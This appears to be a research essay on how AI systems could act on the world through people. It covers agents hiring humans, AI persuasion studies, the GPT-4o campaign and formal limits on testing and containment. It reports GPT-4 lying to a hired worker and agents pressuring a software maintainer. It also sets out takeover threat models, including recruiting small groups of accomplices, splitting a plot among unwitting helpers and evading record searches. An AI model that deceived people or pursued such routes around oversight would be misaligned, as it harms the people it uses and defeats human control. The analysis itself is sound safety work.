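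The researchers set the goal and supplied the TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. One of them operated the web browser on GPT-4's instructions. But nobody told GPT-4 to lie. The test showed that a model could deceive a worker to get a task done, though GPT-4 needed a good deal of help and still failed to log in.

AI agents can now hire people without a researcher operating the browser for them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets software search for workers, post tasks and release payment. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels built for software, although people can use those channels too. The median price was $25 per worker, and the listings had drawn 50,953 applications.

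RentAHuman has far more willing workers than AI employers. Soon after it launched, its own figures showed more than 160,000 people and 81 agents posting jobs, according to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*. The site's *Hire humans for any task* page now claims over 787,000 profiles. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from 31 May and found 72 with a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, all from 20 display names. These labels are a poor guide. In February the site had labelled 300 of its 303 listings "human", including all 99 that came through the software channels, so nobody can say how many AI systems have hired a person there.

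About half of the listings in May required the worker to do something in the physical world. Many of the jobs look like publicity stunts, and the most typical is now holding a sign in a public place, according to Futurism. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a WIRED reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, the agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

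JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that the agent usually works for a company or developer that has connected it to the site. The start-up wanted publicity, and its agent chose how to pursue the reporter. In the GPT-4 test, too, people set the goal and the model picked some of the methods.

AI agents have also hired people for permanent jobs. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two full-time workers. It also made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Andon Labs legally employs them and guarantees their pay, according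 to Fortune (2026). The workers know an AI manages the shop, and they can complain to a human.

### Signatures and money

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI can get people to act without hiring them. They recruited 14,779 British adults and assigned each conversation one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with an AI that tried to get them to sign, and others chatted with one about a neutral topic. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

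The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The AI models that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. Telling the AI to provide facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective approach for getting people to sign, adding 16.2 points. A prompt that let the AI combine all seven separately tested approaches did best, adding 23.7 points. Helping people plan how and when they would act was almost as effective.

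The explanation may be that the AI mostly persuaded one group of people and got another to sign. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. Supporters can be brought to act without changing their minds, so a chatbot that barely changes its users' views, like the one in Kalla's experiment, might still get some of them to act.

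Signing a petition takes about a minute, and the researchers chose the petitions and paid people to have the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that the results carry over to more demanding behaviour or that many people would have such conversations without pay. The sums of money involved have also been small so far. The persuasive conversations in the first petition experiment raised donations to the organisation by 8p on average, and the AI that beat professional canvassers was seeking only part of a £1 bonus.

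Fraud can involve much larger sums. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, describes a woman who lost €830,000 because she believed she was dating an actor. Human criminals set the goal and used AI-generated photos and news articles to help convince her.

### Code and official decisions

An AI can have a larger effect through one person if that person's approval affects many others. The maintainer of shared software, for example, decides whether to accept code from outsiders, and a single approval can put a change on the computer of everyone who installs the next version. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that AI agents had pressured a real software maintainer during testing.

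Professionals have also acted on false statements that nobody intended as influence. Osogami mentions a legal team that filed a court document citing cases ChatGPT had invented, and a professor who insisted on failing students after ChatGPT wrongly claimed to have written their papers. They acted for their own purposes, and neither ChatGPT's developer nor its users had any reason to want the results.

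Senior officials and executives also ask chatbots for advice. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French assistant Le Chat for a second opinion. In March 2026 a Delaware court ruled against Krafton, a games company whose chief executive had asked ChatGPT how to avoid paying up to $250 million to the former owners of a studio it had bought. According to the court, the company had followed much of the chatbot's advice. The executive had set the goal before asking ChatGPT, but the advice affected how he pursued it, and a judge had to undo the result.

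It is hard to tell from cases like these how much an assistant changes important decisions. A prime minister has civil servants and party colleagues who can contradict a bad suggestion, and may ask a chatbot only after making up his mind. No experiment has randomly assigned ministers to make decisions with or without an assistant. But even a slight bias in a model would matter, because officials in ten countries who ask it about the same crisis could all receive advice that leans the same way.

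### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Thousands of people have campaigned to keep an AI model in service. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers protested, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. When OpenAI (2026) announced the model's final retirement, it said some users had told the company that they needed more time to adapt their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It added that this feedback had directly shaped the personalities of two later models.

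OpenAI removed GPT-4o for the second time on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision. More than 21,000 people had signed a petition against the removal by then or soon after (Small, 2026), and some users were building their own versions of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, and several lawsuits over deaths mentioned the model.

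In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) analysed 61,846 X posts that used the campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. People wrote about what they had gained from talking to GPT-4o over a long period, and many did not accept the newer models as adequate replacements. They also made demands about how companies should retire models. The posts come from people who chose to join the campaign, so they don't show how the average user felt.

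The users set this goal themselves. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on people's approval, and a model that pleases its users may gain defenders even if neither the company nor the model tries to recruit them. A system that aimed to stay in service would benefit from the same attachment. The campaign also shows that even a large number of supporters can do little without control over the computers. The 21,000 petitioners had no way to copy GPT-4o, as a single employee with access to its weights could have done.

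### The argument for losing control

Several writers have argued that an AI could take control through people even if it had no robots or weapons. Bostrom made this argument in *Superintelligence*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a version of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Developers build an AI that is much better than people at planning and persuasion, and training gives it a goal that conflicts with human interests.
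2. Money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal, so the AI tries to acquire them. It hides its intentions for as long as people could still switch it off.
3. It has no body, but it can pay, persuade, deceive or threaten people who do.
4. It needs only a few of them. In a scenario that Yudkowsky published in 2008 and Bostrom retells, the AI needs a single person who will receive some parcels and mix the contents, because the AI has designed what is in them.
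5. It can choose people whose positions give them unusual power, such as the staff who guard the AI or advise a government.
6. Once it has machines that can do physical work, it no longer needs human helpers.

The first two steps describe a long-term planning agent. Michael Cohen and colleagues have warned that such an agent could deceive people and "thwart human control", and Osogami quotes them in support of stricter regulation. No one has shown that an agent of this kind exists. The agents that hired shop workers and pursued a reporter worked towards goals people had given them.

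The cases above are better evidence for the third step. Workers will do small jobs for an employer they can't identify, and at least one believed a model's lie about who it was. But these jobs were cheap and lawful, and a person who will hold a sign for $25 might well refuse to help with a crime. The fourth step depends on technology that the AI would have to invent. If its plan called for factories or an army, a few helpers would not be enough.

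The fourth and fifth steps are also in tension. A plan that involves only a few people has to involve the right ones, and people with access to dangerous materials or an AI's weights have more to lose than someone who signs a petition and tend to have colleagues who check what they do.

### Could a plot stay secret?

Most helpers wouldn't have a secret to keep. The shop workers in San Francisco know whom they work for, and the people who wanted GPT-4o back campaigned in public. A plot to take power would have to stay secret, because people would try to stop it if they found out.

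Suppose that *n* people know about a plot, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it. Then

chance that nobody reports it = (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With 500 helpers and a 1% chance for each, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The table shows how much the result depends on both numbers.

| Helpers who know | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | 1% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 59% |
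| 50 | 95% | 61% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% | practically zero |

So the need for secrecy is a much stronger objection to a plot with hundreds of accomplices than to one with five. This is why the argument relies so heavily on the claim that a few people would be enough.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure could be far lower. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three real scandals to estimate that each person involved had about a four-in-a-million chance of exposing the secret in a given year. At that rate, 500 people would have a 98% chance of keeping a secret for ten years. But Grimes generally counted everyone who might have known, so the rate among people who did know was probably higher. The people involved also worked for institutions, such as the US National Security Agency, that could dismiss or prosecute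 them. Most people would have a stronger reason to speak up if they were helping an AI against the rest of humanity, but they would need to understand that they were helping it do that.

A report also has to reach someone who believes it. If each helper has a 1% chance of reporting the plot, but the authorities take only one report in ten seriously, each helper has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. A plot with 500 helpers would then have a 61% chance of surviving.

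The formula treats the helpers as independent, which they might not be. If half of all possible plots were so well disguised that no helper would ever report them, and each helper in the other half had a 2% chance of reporting, the average would still be 1%, but a plot with 500 helpers would have about a 50% chance of staying secret. A single planner behind every approach could produce this kind of correlation, either by disguising the plot well from every helper or by giving itself away to all of them in the same way.

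The calculation leaves out the people who refuse, who may report the approach. They can make recruiting a small conspiracy riskier than running it. If one person in ten agrees to join, an AI that wants five accomplices has to approach about 50 people, and 45 will refuse. If each of them has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, the chance that none does is about 0.9%.

A widely used assistant would have some advantages in recruitment. It could look for suitable people among its existing users, as the small model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to pick out the 2% who would welcome harmful encouragement. It could also sound them out with ordinary questions, so that unsympathetic people would never notice they were being approached. However, every message would leave a record on the company's computers, which would be a serious obstacle if the company searches its records for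 recruitment attempts, unless the AI runs on computers its developer doesn't control.

### Helpers who don't know what they are part of

An AI might reduce the risk of being reported by dividing a plot into tasks that don't reveal it. Someone asked only to collect a parcel wouldn't know there was a plot to report. Honest customers already hire people this way on RentAHuman, where workers see a description of the task but not its purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found that these workers had no reliable way to tell whether their employer was a person or software. The worker in the GPT-4 test did become suspicious, but a lie was enough to reassure them.

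Dividing the work makes it harder to control. A worker who doesn't know what a job is for can't tell when the instructions contain a mistake, or what to do if the shop is closed. If a plan has *k* parts, and each has a probability *r* of going right, then

chance that every part goes right = *r*ᵏ.

If a plan has 50 parts that must all succeed, and each has a 95% chance of success, the plan has about an 8% chance of working. An AI could assign each part to two people, so that a part fails only if both of them fail. That raises the plan's chance to about 88%, but it requires 100 workers instead of 50 and a way to tell good work from bad. Both workers could also fail for the same reason if their instructions contained a mistake.

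Checking a stranger's work is difficult. In May 2026, 37% of RentAHuman's listings required a photo as proof of the work, and 31% required proof of the worker's identity. YeckehZaare scored the demands in each listing from 0 to 5, and more than half of the listings scored 4 or 5. The employers, most of them apparently human, evidently don't expect to get what they pay for without evidence. Just over half of the listings had been cancelled by the time YeckehZaare collected them, although a cancelled listing doesn't prove that a worker failed. Workers can also be too slow. In the GPT-4 test, the worker's answer took longer to arrive than the captcha allowed.

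Each request for proof also gives the worker a clue about what the AI is trying to do. A worker who has to photograph a locked door from three angles may wonder why, and so may a second worker who receives the same request. Asking for less evidence would arouse less suspicion, but the AI would then be less sure of what had happened.

People in ordinary companies can cooperate on a project without understanding it. Thousands of workers, for example, contribute to a phone without seeing the whole design. But a phone company has managers who understand the plan and can sort out problems. It also makes the same phone millions of times, which gives it many chances to correct its mistakes, while a secret plot may have to work the first time.

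Copies of an AI could do the managers' job. Human plotters who need 50 supervisors have to trust 50 people, while an AI could run 50 copies of itself if the copies could communicate. Fewer people, possibly none, would then have to know the plan. The workers would be no more reliable, and so far an AI agent has had trouble scheduling staff even in a single shop with two employees and its owners' open support.

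## Why is the set of possible effects hard to bound?

An assistant's replies could have effects other than a plot run through unwitting helpers, and nobody has a complete list of them. A developer who wanted to show that none of these effects is terrible could try to enumerate the replies, check each one, or test the model on sample conversations, but none of these methods gives a useful limit on the effects of a system with a billion users. However, most replies change very little, and the effects a system could choose and reliably produce may be far fewer than the effects that might happen.

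### Counting the outputs

Suppose an assistant talks with *N* people for *T* turns each, and has *k* distinguishable replies to choose from at every turn. Then

number of joint outputs = *k*ᴺᵀ.

If the assistant gives each of 1,000 people a yes or no, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible combinations of answers. A computer that examined a billion combinations a second would need more than 10²⁸⁴ years to examine them all.

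This count leaves out that the assistant can respond to what people write. Take a conversation of three turns in which the user and then the assistant can each say only yes or no. The assistant can give eight possible sequences of replies. But a rule for choosing its replies has to cover 14 situations (two after the user's first message, four after the second and eight after the third), so there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible rules.

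Training makes most combinations of replies very unlikely, but a great many remain. If a model answers "yes" 99% of the time, about ten people in 1,000 will get a "no", and there are about 10²³ ways to choose those ten.

The counting argument proves that nobody can check every combination, but not that the combinations lead to many different outcomes. In the card game beggar-my-neighbour, the order of the deck determines the whole game. A deck has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, but a two-player game has only two possible winners. Similarly, if all 1,000 people had asked whether to put the milk in their tea first, all 10³⁰¹ combinations would lead to nearly the same world.

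### How many outcomes a message can select

Information theory limits the number of outcomes an AI's output can select among. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so there are 2ⁿ possible messages of *n* bits. If everything else in the world stays the same, each message leads to one outcome, so an output of *n* bits can select among at most 2ⁿ outcomes, or fewer if some messages have the same result.

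| Output | Bits | Most outcomes it could select among |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One yes or no a day for a year | 365 | about 10¹¹⁰ |
| One bit in each of 4.5 billion replies, ChatGPT's estimated daily traffic | 4.5 billion | a number with over a billion digits |

The limit is useful when a system has very few possible outputs. A fire alarm can only ring or stay silent, so an engineer can examine both cases. Timing adds more cases, since an alarm that may ring in any one of 60 minutes, or not at all, has 61 possible outputs. For an assistant that writes paragraphs to a billion people, the limit is too large to rule anything out.

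The limit also covers only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are. One bit is enough to launch a missile if someone has connected the system to a launcher.

### Steering takes information

An AI can choose a message without controlling what happens next. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on control that depends on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, expressed here in bits. A fair coin flipped and hidden under a cup has one bit of entropy, while a coin that is certain to be heads up has none. Anything that reliably brings a system into a chosen state has to reduce the system's entropy.

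In *open-loop* control, the controller acts without observing the system, and in *closed-loop* control it observes first. The theorem is

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*).

Here Δ*H*(closed) is the reduction in entropy that a controller achieves with observation, Δ*H*(open) is the largest reduction possible without observation, and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that the controller *C* has gained about the system's state *X*. Each bit of information lets the controller reduce entropy by at most one additional bit.

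Suppose you want a coin under a cup to show heads, and you can only turn it over or leave it alone. If you can't look, neither choice improves your chances. If you look, you gain one bit of information and can guarantee heads. But some actions work without observation because they lead to the same result from many different starting states. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* gives the example of a hand brake, which slows a car whether or not the driver knows its speed.

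Sending everybody a message telling them to vote requires little knowledge of the recipients. Kalla's stealth chatbot, however, had to know each user's view to argue against it. An AI can learn this kind of thing through conversation, because people tell an assistant what they believe and what they plan to do this week, and often explain why an argument didn't persuade them.

Information about people makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it. An assistant may know exactly how a user will vote and still have no argument that would change the user's mind. The information is also scattered across separate conversations, though the company's stored records bring it together. An operator with access to those records, or a system that could search them, would have far more information than a single copy of the assistant does.

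### Harmless replies that do harm together

Replies that are harmless individually can cause harm in combination, so checking them one at a time is not enough. Suppose an assistant tells a warehouse guard that Friday is a good night to take off, because little is due to arrive. It also advises an electrician to switch off the warehouse alarm for repairs on Friday, when the offices are empty, and a decorator to leave the fire door open that night so that the paint can dry. Each answer is sensible, and none of the three people knows about the other two. Together, the answers leave the warehouse open and unguarded on Friday night, with no alarm.

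A thief could have directed the assistant to do this, a long-term planning agent could have arranged it, or it could be a coincidence. The replies would read the same in every case, so a reviewer who saw only one reply would have no reason to object.

A reply that is harmless when one person receives it can cause harm when everyone does. Suppose a bank can repay only a tenth of its deposits at short notice. After a worrying news story, its customers ask an assistant whether to move their savings. It would be reasonable to advise any one customer to do so, but if customers with more than a tenth of the deposits follow that advice, the bank runs out of cash.

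If ChatGPT gives 4.5 billion replies a day, those replies form about 10¹⁹ pairs and 10²⁸ groups of three. A computer that checked a billion pairs a second would take about 320 years to check one day's pairs. A developer could skip most combinations, since a poem and an answer to a tax question are unlikely to have a combined effect, but skipping replies on unrelated topics would also skip the warehouse replies unless the developer already knew that they concerned the same building.

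Osogami accepts that developers can recognise and remove individually harmful actions, and that a few actions together may carry little more risk than one. He argues that nobody can be sure this holds for thousands or millions of actions that an agent has optimised together. In the simplest form of his reasoning, if every sequence shorter than *T* actions has proved very safe, then a sequence of *T* actions probably has low risk too. This inference is reasonable where danger grows gradually, but it fails for the bank, where withdrawals of 9% of deposits do no lasting damage and give little warning of what will happen at 11%.

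Thresholds of this kind also matter for deliberate misuse. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a small group of hackers who can attack familiar systems but would give up on a target that runs unfamiliar software. An AI system explains how the software is organised, interprets some logs and adapts existing code. A developer might permit each kind of help because honest programmers ask for it too, but the combination could make the attack feasible.

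Großmann concludes that a group of AIs may behave badly even if each one is *aligned*, meaning that it acts in accordance with human intentions or values. He cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations out of AI agents trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents did, but their solutions were less ethical. Großmann acknowledges that the studies he cites don't establish that each agent was perfectly aligned to begin with, but they are evidence that today's safety training doesn't carry over reliably to groups. The bank example illustrates his conclusion better, because every reply in it could be exactly what a careful human adviser would write.

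### What a clean test proves

If nobody can check every reply, a developer can still test a sample. Suppose a model gets through *n* test conversations without a single bad event. If the true rate of bad events is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Test conversations with no bad event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Bad events this would allow in 1.2 billion conversations |
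|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3.6 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,600 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3.6 |

A million clean test conversations are thus compatible with up to 3,600 bad events if each of ChatGPT's weekly users has one conversation. The true number could be zero, and the formula for rare responses gives the expected number of cases only if the rate is known. To lower the bound to one event, the developer would need 3.6 billion clean tests, three times the number of conversations the bound covers.

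The calculation assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, but users think of things that testers don't, and what they ask changes with the news. It also assumes that the testers know what to look for. OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy of the April 2025 update because none of them measured it. Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, points out more generally that abilities and risks can go undetected if nobody tests for them. One of his examples is an AI that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy and unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents.

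A small test can provide more information if researchers record probabilities instead of passes and failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each question's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply will show some unwanted behaviour. If a question draws dangerous instructions once in 10,000 attempts, the model will pass an ordinary test on it almost every time, but researchers can still measure the risk.

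Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one question in *n* reaches. The researchers found that, among the riskiest questions, −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time *n* grows tenfold.

For example, suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when questions are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, one question in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about one in 460, and one in 100,000 at least about one in 60. A danger that looked negligible in the test would then be common among the worst questions that real users ask.

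In experiments on instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the worst question among 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings for this kind of forecast, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

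This partly solves the problem of rare behaviour, but only for behaviour that the developer has thought to name. The method also relies on the ten riskiest questions in the test, so an unlucky selection can make the forecast inaccurate. And 90,000 questions is about two seconds of ChatGPT's traffic at the estimated rate, so these experiments can't show whether the pattern holds over a year.

### Effects that appear later or somewhere else

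Even a test that caught every bad reply would miss some effects, because they depend on what people and institutions do afterwards. Suppose a hospital's AI makes mistakes in 4% of cases, and the staff catch 95% of them. Two mistakes per 1,000 cases get through. A new model cuts the error rate to 2%, but the staff come to trust it and catch only half of its mistakes. Ten per 1,000 cases now get through, although a test of the model alone would show an improvement.

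*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the most consequential failure may be the erosion of people's ability to notice, dispute and correct errors, rather than a single catastrophic output. On this view, people in dangerous occupations stay safe by reporting mistakes and learning from them, and a modest error rate becomes a serious problem when they stop.

Decisions can also change the evidence used to make later decisions. Großmann describes a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues. Police find more crime where they patrol. If software uses those findings to decide where to send patrols, it sends more police to the same areas, and they find still more crime there. This feedback can keep intensifying even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go, because nobody is recording it elsewhere.

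A similar feedback loop could form through language models' training data, because some of the internet text they learn from now comes from other models. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) cites research in *Nature* on *model collapse*, in which models that train indiscriminately on other models' output gradually lose information about the original data. Carefully mixed artificial data can sometimes help, so the result depends on how developers select the data.

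A bias could return by the same route. Suppose that training gives each new model a fresh bias of size *b*, and that the model also inherits a fraction *g* of its predecessor's total bias. After many generations,

total bias = *b*/(1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.5, the final bias is twice the original, and if *g* is 0.9, it is ten times as large. If *g* is 1 or more, the bias keeps growing. A test of the first model would measure only *b*. Nobody has published a value of *g* for a commercial assistant, and developers who filter their training data may keep *g* close to zero.

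Nobody needs to coordinate effects like these. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that institutions can pass a shared model's errors to one another without any AI directing the process. In a fragile enough system, a single action could start a series of failures that continues after the AI has stopped. But anyone who claims this could happen has to specify the action, explain how the damage would spread, and name the barriers that would have to fail. The lack of a complete list of possible effects isn't enough to support the claim.

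### What computability theory proves

A mathematical proof of safety would avoid the limits of testing. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, published in a journal in 2021, showed that no general method can supply such proofs for every possible program. Their argument uses the *halting problem*. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can examine every other program, together with its input, and always tell correctly whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The proof then takes four steps:

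1. Suppose someone has written a perfect harm-checker, which can examine any program and its input and always tell whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program *A*. Write a new program that runs *A* inside the computer, where it can't affect anyone, and does something harmful if *A* ever stops.
3. The new program harms people if *A* stops, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. The harm-checker could therefore tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm-checker.

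Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as input. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that blocks the machine whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise.

The word "otherwise" matters because the proof does not rule out a checker that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones too. Similarly, a guard who turns away everyone without a ticket will keep out all the gatecrashers, along with a few guests who left their tickets at home. Such a checker might be so strict that the machine became useless, but that would be a practical problem rather than a mathematical one.

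The theorem also concerns all possible programs, so it implies little about any particular one. For example, a programmer can prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee and are confident that none will start a nuclear war. They doubt that anyone could be as confident about a superintelligence, but they accept that computability theory can't settle that question.

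Current models also differ from the programs in the proof. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of calculation and always finishes, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. If its input has *L* bits, a developer could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. But 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of plain text, already give 10³⁰¹ inputs, the same number as before and far too many to check. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, instead of trying to prove something about a finished model.

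Some methods avoid checking every input, but Großmann collects results that show their limits. For a common type of neural network, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. These are also worst-case results, so a particular network may be easy to verify.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes whether the impossibility proof covers containment. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program outputs, but Fox argues that containment also depends on how the program works. A machine might write a secret into its memory, where someone could read it, and then erase it before producing a harmless output. Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program works, so on Fox's definition it remains open whether a general test for containment is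 possible.

Fox still suspects that it isn't, partly because a contained machine could talk someone into reprogramming it. He cites five experiments in which Yudkowsky played the machine and tried to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to release him, using only a chat window. Yudkowsky succeeded in three. Five games between people are weak evidence about AI, but they point to a problem that all the proofs set aside by assuming that somebody has defined harm precisely enough for a computer to check. If the harm results from what a reader does, the definition has to include how that reader will respond.

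### Possible effects and steerable effects

A possible effect is *steerable* if a system could choose it in advance and reliably bring it about. An operator who wants to win an election needs steerable effects, as does an AI with a goal of its own, but there may be few of them. Most replies change nothing that matters. Societies are also hard to predict, and a system can't choose replies for their results if it can't predict those results.

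Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and they doubt that intelligence alone would give a system control over events. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In slides on the essay for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes limits on computation, limits on knowledge and limits intrinsic to the task, and remarks that most tasks aren't like chess. A chess program has complete information about the board and can compute what each move allows, whereas someone forecasting an election lacks most of the relevant facts, and more computing power won't provide them.

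The unpredictability of individuals also reduces the number of outcomes a system can choose between. Suppose that one reply makes a person 50% likely to attend a meeting and another makes them 51% likely. Kalla's stealth chatbot had an effect of about this size. The choice of reply carries about 0.00007 bits of information about what the person will do, so a system needs at least 14,000 people to convey one bit, the amount needed to choose between two outcomes. With 1,000 people, a system could send 10³⁰¹ different combinations of yes and no but could not reliably choose between even two outcomes.

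The same calculation gives a different answer for 1.2 billion people. The system's replies could convey about 87,000 bits, enough to distinguish 2⁸⁷⁰⁰⁰ patterns of behaviour. Nearly all of these patterns would differ only in who went to which meeting, which would matter to hardly anyone. So the noise makes it very hard to steer a small group, while the number of steerable effects in a large population depends mostly on how many of the patterns matter to anyone. The calculation does, however, treat people as independent of one another.

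An AI can also do harm without anyone steering it toward that harm. Nobody intended the GPT-4o update to make the model sycophantic, and an assistant could start a bank run without planning to. Even deliberate steering can do accidental damage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that when an AI pursues an apparently innocuous goal, it will be hard to anticipate and prevent the harm it does along the way. Because society is unpredictable, it is hard to control, but it is also hard for a developer to rule out accidents.

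Narayanan and Kapoor would accept much of this. Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, treats the social effects of AI as hard to foresee, which is one reason they want societies to become more resilient. Großmann agrees with them that an AI's effects depend on people and institutions, but adds that institutions change in response. For example, officials running a public consultation can cope with the comments when each takes a person an evening to write. If an AI can write hundreds in a minute, the officials may have to change the procedure, with consequences that nobody planned.

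It is also unclear how long society will remain as unpredictable to AI as it is now. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes developers who claim that their systems predict events better than the best human forecasters. One developer reported beating the stock market by 25% with investments whose profit didn't depend on the market rising, and beating two prediction markets by similar margins. The essay accepts these claims but allows that luck could explain that developer's results. *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion are already failing.

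The evidence on persuasion is less clear. AI systems have beaten champion debaters at changing people's opinions on policy, but few of those people had anything to lose by changing their minds. An AI that can forecast an election also may not be able to predict how its own replies would affect the result.

Some predictions are easier to get right because they help cause what they predict. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI whose election forecasts influence the outcome. Similarly, if a widely trusted assistant told its users that a bank was about to fail, their withdrawals could make it fail, even if the assistant knew very little about banking. A system could steer such effects without an accurate model of society if enough people believed it.

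For other effects, better measurement may buy little extra foresight. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles at every step, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely allows a forecast to run only about ten steps longer. Touchette and Lloyd apply their theorem to a simple case, the equation

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ),

which for some values of *r* produces a sequence that never settles down. If small differences grow by a factor of 2^λ at each step, a controller has to gather at least λ bits of information per step to keep *x* close to a chosen value. With enough information, tiny adjustments to *r* will do it. The controller doesn't have to forecast far ahead, because it can keep observing and correcting.

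An assistant that talks with the same people every day could try an argument, see how they respond, and adjust. It might therefore be able to steer some effects even if nobody could have predicted the whole course of events, much as a thermostat heats a house without a weather forecast. This would suit a gradual aim, such as turning a town against a new road over a year. It would help much less with a one-time election or a plot that a single mistake would ruin.

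## What would make the range of effects smaller?

A developer can narrow an assistant's effects by restricting what it can output, what its training rewards, or how long it can act before a person checks its work. The limits with the strongest guarantees would remove most of what people use assistants for, and researchers have tried them mainly in simple test environments. Milder measures, such as giving each new model to a random group of users first, fit existing products better but leave many more effects possible.

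### Oracles with a short list of answers

An *oracle* is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses ways of controlling an oracle and finds considerable challenges even in this narrow design. The main difficulty is that people act on the answers.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a worst case in which an oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, has the goal of escaping human control, and has at least one possible answer that would let it escape. The oracle will give that answer if it can. A *low-bandwidth oracle* can't, because it has to choose from a short list of answers that people have checked in advance.

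Suppose a town council wants to know which of eight sites is best for a new school, and the system can reply only with a number from 1 to 8. The reply carries three bits, so it can select among at most eight outcomes, and the councillors can consider each one before they ask. If site 6 is on a flood plain, they can rule it out beforehand. The worst the system can then do, whatever its motives, is name the worst of the remaining seven sites. It can't flatter the councillors, invent a traffic survey or persuade them to connect it to the internet.

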